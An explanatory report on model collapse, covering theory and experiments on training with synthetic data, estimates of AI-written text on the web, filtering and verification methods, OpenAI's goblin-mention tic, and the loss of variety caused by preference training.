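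The proof assumes that probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change and that different parameter values describe different distributions. It also assumes that the same outputs are possible under every parameter value and that the data carry information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir argued that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately, but did not prove it for any large model.

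They also showed that accumulation can fail without such conditions, even for methods that work well on real data. For any sample size, they constructed a family of distributions in which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being bad, even though the original data are still in the training set. In another family, the models always collapse eventually, and larger batches barely delay it. These examples are artificial, but they rule out any general claim that keeping the original data is enough to prevent collapse.

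Models trained on web data also learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represented this as a network with arrows from each source to the models that learn from it. For linear regression and a broad class of related estimators, they proved that error stays under control if every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as natural data. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a model that learns from it, even if the second model also learns from a stable source.

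### How little real data is enough

In June 2026, Caswell wrote in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop* that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent AI from degrading itself. The French science site Techno-Science.net also covered the prevention of collapse in *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), citing a paper in Physical Review Letters.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for avoiding collapse when estimating bell curves in any number of dimensions. All data accumulate, and each new batch mixes synthetic samples with fresh real ones, without labels to tell them apart. For each generation, the paper multiplies the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far. If the sum of these products grows without limit, the estimated curve converges to the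 true one; otherwise, some error remains permanently.

With batches of equal size, the batch in generation t makes up about 1/t of the data. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, then passes the test, because the sum of 0.01/t grows without limit. The real share can also shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/ln t. If it shrinks like 1/√t, the sum is finite and the estimate never becomes exact. With no fresh real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value, which is consistent with the limit of 1.645 found in linear regression.

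However, convergence can be extremely slow. When more than half of each batch is real, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. At 10 per cent real data it takes 32 times as much, and at 1 per cent about 10¹⁵ times. In the simulations, a pool of a million samples, a tenth of them real, gave an estimate only about as accurate as a hundred real samples would. Discarding the synthetic samples, if they could be identified, would leave 100,000 real ones, about a thousand times as much useful data.

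Turgeman and Tirer also trained a small diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. At every share of real data they tested, image quality stayed better than in the first generation. Without fresh real data, quality never improved, but its decline remained bounded. When the share of real data was low, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggested that their simple model and training method might be responsible.

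Rare items can still disappear even when the mean and spread slowly but certainly approach the right values. In Gilestro's drift model, a little fresh data preserved most of the overall diversity, but preserving rare items required far more.

Another approach is to change how models learn. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in npj Artificial Intelligence in which researchers changed the training objective of language models. Predictions a model already makes with high confidence counted for less, which left more weight on less common patterns. With this change, the models tolerated a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before showing signs of collapse. The method delayed the decay but did not eliminate it.

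## Whether today's models and training data show the decay

Most experiments on model collapse used small models and a controlled supply of data. Commercial developers start with web text of mixed origin and select what their models train on. Their models would decay in the same way only if large amounts of AI output remained after that selection.

### AI text on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that about one in ten English-language web pages showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

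The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. The researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program that uses statistical differences between human and AI writing to score each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so their figures include human writing that AI had edited.

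The figure for recent pages, 35 per cent, is based on fewer pages than the figure for the whole web. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages from the July sample, and dated pages are not a random selection of the web. However, Pew cites a study by Dolezal and colleagues that used the Internet Archive and a different method, and also found 35 per cent for newly published websites.

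AI detectors sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI text. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was little AI text to find, so most of those flags were probably wrong. An error of that size hardly affects a figure of 10 per cent, but it matters more for university and government sites, where the share in 2026 was also about 1 per cent. The share was about 9 per cent on .com sites and about 5 per cent on .org sites. It is harder to estimate how much AI text the program misses.

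Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector from the same company. The two tools agreed on 96 per cent of the pages, but because each flags few pages, they would have agreed on about 90 per cent by chance. Pew reports a kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Assuming both tools flagged equally many pages, only about 63 per cent of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The overall shares of pages flagged were closer, partly because Pew chose the 0.2 cut-off to bring Open Pangram's results into line with the commercial tool's.

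Word counts support the trend without relying on a detector. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, the em dash was about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though it remained rare. Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled, but nearly all of that rise had happened by the first half of 2024. Some of these changes may come from people who have picked up the style.

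A study by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, found higher figures. It ran three detectors on more than 55,000 randomly selected articles, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). The share written mostly by AI reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48 per cent in the second year, then levelled off at about half from January 2025. Graphite counted only articles of at least 100 words, whereas Pew sampled web pages of every kind. Pew's share for the whole web was still rising in 2026. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau because the AI share of everything online keeps growing if half of all new articles come from AI every year.

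### From web pages to training sets

New pages are only part of the web, and training sets also draw on older crawls, books and computer code. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) nevertheless described Pew's share of new pages as "exactly the diet" that researchers had warned could make the next models worse. Even a developer who used the whole July 2026 crawl without filtering would find signs of AI on 10 per cent of pages, not 35. Long documents also count for more than short ones in training, and developers can repeat the sources they trust.

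Filtering also changes the share. If a filter removes two thirds of the AI pages and mistakenly discards 5 per cent of the human ones, the AI share falls from 10 per cent to just under 4. A developer who deliberately adds synthetic data can push the share far above the level found on the web. Pew's figures therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the synthetic share of a commercial training set.

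Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still get the pre-chatbot web text that accumulation requires. But old crawls don't cover events, slang or discoveries from after 2022. For those, developers have to sort through newer web text or pay for human work.

### Filtering and checking

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens whole batches of documents for AI text by comparing each batch with text from before generative AI became common. Its score combines the variety of words, the rate at which rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of how predictable the text is. Those estimates usually differ less for AI text than for human text.

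Legal documents, clinical notes and source code are repetitive even when people write them. With a simple threshold, false alarms ran at four times the intended rate, and better calibration brought them close to it. In a small fine-tuning test, AI text in the training data did not measurably lower accuracy, but a filter that removed more text than was actually synthetic could do harm. Myakala and colleagues did not use text from long chains of models, so the result provides little evidence about repeated generations.

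A checker can add information that the generator lacks, while a filter only removes data. For example, a test shows whether a model's computer program works, and proof-checking software can verify each step of a formal proof. These results do not depend on the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Checking solutions still tilts the training data towards problems the model can already solve. Suppose a model solves one type of problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 0.1 per cent. If it tries every problem four times and the checker keeps the correct solutions, about 76 per cent of problems of the first type will have a solution in the next training set, but only 0.4 per cent of the second.

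*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows how far correction can stabilise a loop. Each generation continues training on the original real data plus λ synthetic examples for every real one. The strength of the correction is γ, with γ = 0 meaning no correction. At γ = 1, the corrected data are an even mixture of the current model's output and the output of the best attainable model.

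In the simplest case, the best attainable model matches the real data exactly and the first model is already close to it. The loop is then stable if λ is below (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). Without correction, this allows up to half as many synthetic examples as real ones. With perfect correction the limit approaches one for one. The share of the first model's error that survives each round is at most

λ / ((1 − λ)(1 + γ))

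With λ = 0.4, at most 1.7 per cent of that error remains after ten rounds without correction, and less than 0.002 per cent with γ = 1. Errors from finite samples persist in both cases, though correction reduces them too.

To test the idea, Gillman and colleagues trained a diffusion model that generates human movement from written descriptions. After 50 generations without correction, the movements no longer matched the descriptions and violated the laws of physics. When a physics simulator corrected the synthetic movements, the model still produced good motion, even with as many synthetic examples as real ones. But the theorem assumes a better corrector than any simulator. A simulator can repair an impossible jump, but in this experiment only the real data in the mixture could supply a style of dance that the model had stopped producing.

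Where no simulator or test exists, a stronger model can do the checking. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, had small language models write their own practice problems, while a stronger model verified the answers. Each round added new problems to the earlier ones and restarted training from the same base model. Their selection method, KITE, identifies skills a model lacks and prompts it to write problems that require those skills. It then keeps the problems for which the model produces several different but plausible answers.

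Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, began with an average of 71.10 per cent on four tests of mathematics, science and academic knowledge. Its average afterwards depended on the training data:

| Training data | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None added | 71.10 |
| Problems generated from a few examples | 71.20 |
| Problems generated with the older Self-Instruct method | 71.45 |
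| Human data | 71.92 |
| Problems chosen with KITE | 72.86 |

The gain is less than two points, and the stronger model's answers brought outside knowledge into the loop. But a model that trained mainly on problems it wrote itself still improved slightly more than one that trained on human data.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on accumulated synthetic data without their selection method. It improved at problems about data and money, which it already handled well, but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. They attribute this pattern to models writing too many problems of the kinds they can already solve. An average score can hide the decline in the weaker areas.

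Commercial developers also reuse model output on purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes using answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning as examples in later fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning uses a reward score to make some answers more likely. This reuse is selective, but only for qualities that the developer has thought to score or filter.

### Claims that released models have got worse

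*AI staje się coraz głupsza?* ("Is AI getting ever more stupid?"), published in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita on 23 June 2026 under a headline about "Habsburg AI", shows how a laboratory result can become a claim about current products. The article opens with scientists at Oxford and Cambridge warning that the quality of AI answers is falling. This probably refers to work by Shumailov and colleagues, who included researchers at both universities. Their language-model experiment used a small model in a loop they had built, and they did not compare successive versions of ChatGPT or any other product.

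The experts quoted in the article were more cautious than its opening. Michał Grega, head of the company Aiseemo, described the risk as a gradual loss of rare cases, not AI getting "more stupid" in the everyday sense. Marek Jeleśniański, an analyst of language models, found it hard to see current models as worse than earlier ones, although they sometimes do worse in particular areas or interpret a prompt differently. He attributed this to several factors, including adaptation to a mass audience. Jacek Gralak, AI director at Transition Technologies PSC, warned that people misread such studies, sometimes because they sell older kinds of software and benefit from doubts about AI.

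Experiments give some reason to worry about larger models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran ten rounds of self-training with either a single model or several models that shared their output. In the main experiment, the total amount of data was fixed, so each model in a group of four received a quarter of it. A single model did best at first, but four models had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. The single model collapsed more severely at 350 million parameters than at 125 million.

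If that pattern held at commercial scale, being larger would not protect a model. But 350 million parameters is tiny by commercial standards, and the main experiment replaced each round's data with new output. Adding 10 per cent original text in each round reduced the damage. Hodel and West consider a study at real-world scale infeasible because of the cost and the many other factors that affect performance.

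Released models show no general decline in ability. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the best scores on difficult tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming rose steeply while AI text spread across the web. This rules out a collapse large enough to outweigh other improvements. Better training methods and more computing power could still conceal a smaller loss, so the models might have improved faster on cleaner data. Such a loss would count as collapse under the strictest of the eight definitions.

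Test scores are also a poor measure of variety. In a typical test, a model answers each question once and is scored against a known solution. It loses no marks for solving every problem by the same method, or for always writing the same kind of story when given a free choice. To detect a loss of variety, researchers have to collect many answers to the same open-ended request and measure how much they differ.

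### ChatGPT's goblins

In spring 2026, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins. One user who asked about camera lenses got a suggestion involving "Filthy Neon Sparkle Goblin Mode". In Pivot to AI's *OpenAI GPT 5.5 goes Goblin Mode* (2026), the podcaster David Gerard said this looked like visible model collapse, with "some weird bit of data overrepresented more and more". He blamed training on earlier models' output, since any recent crawl of the internet includes AI text.

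OpenAI traced the habit to a different starting point, a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The reward favoured metaphors with creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of their mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the other responses.

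Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt for the Nerdy personality, so the model had carried the style over to responses where the prompt was absent. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

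Gerard was therefore right that there was a loop. A model produced the tic, its answers entered the fine-tuning data, and training on them made the tic more likely. However, the loop OpenAI described ran through examples the company had selected, not AI text from the web.

The episode fits the usual account of collapse poorly in other ways. Repeated random sampling usually eliminates a rare word, but "goblin" became more common because a reward favoured it. In biological terms, this is selection rather than drift. OpenAI reported no accompanying fall in ability. The closest match among the eight definitions of collapse is the appearance of output with no counterpart in the real data, but even that fits poorly because people do use the word.

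How much the recursive step contributed is unclear. OpenAI wrote that reusing such answers can spread or reinforce a tic, but it did not measure that effect separately. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the creature words out of its training data. To separate the causes, it would have to train otherwise identical models, one with only the reward and one with only the reused answers.

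### Variety lost in preference training

Much of the sameness people notice in chatbots may have nothing to do with recursive training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers commonly train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

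A common version of this method also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has five ways to open a story, each with a probability of 20 per cent. If one scores 1, the others score 0 and β is 0.25, the favoured opening rises to about 93 per cent. This takes a single round of training, and it would happen even if people had written every word of the original data.

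*mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses its title as the name for this loss of variety. According to the essay, the loss persists because it often makes the default output look better and is noticeable only across a large body of output. It also makes models worse at imitating a varied population, which matters to researchers who use them to simulate people in psychology or economics. Mode collapse closely resembles sampling bias, since in both cases people trade variety for quality.

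The two kinds of loss call for different tests and remedies. If a chatbot is less varied than its base model, preference training or another late stage is responsible. If each new base model is less varied than the one before, recursion becomes a more plausible cause. When a reward always favours the same opening, a different reward or a larger β would help, but keeping old human text in the first stage of training would do little.

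In practice the two can combine. The essay notes that researchers and companies use OpenAI's models to generate, rate and rewrite samples, often to build competing models. The next model may then start training on text that preference training has already made much less varied.
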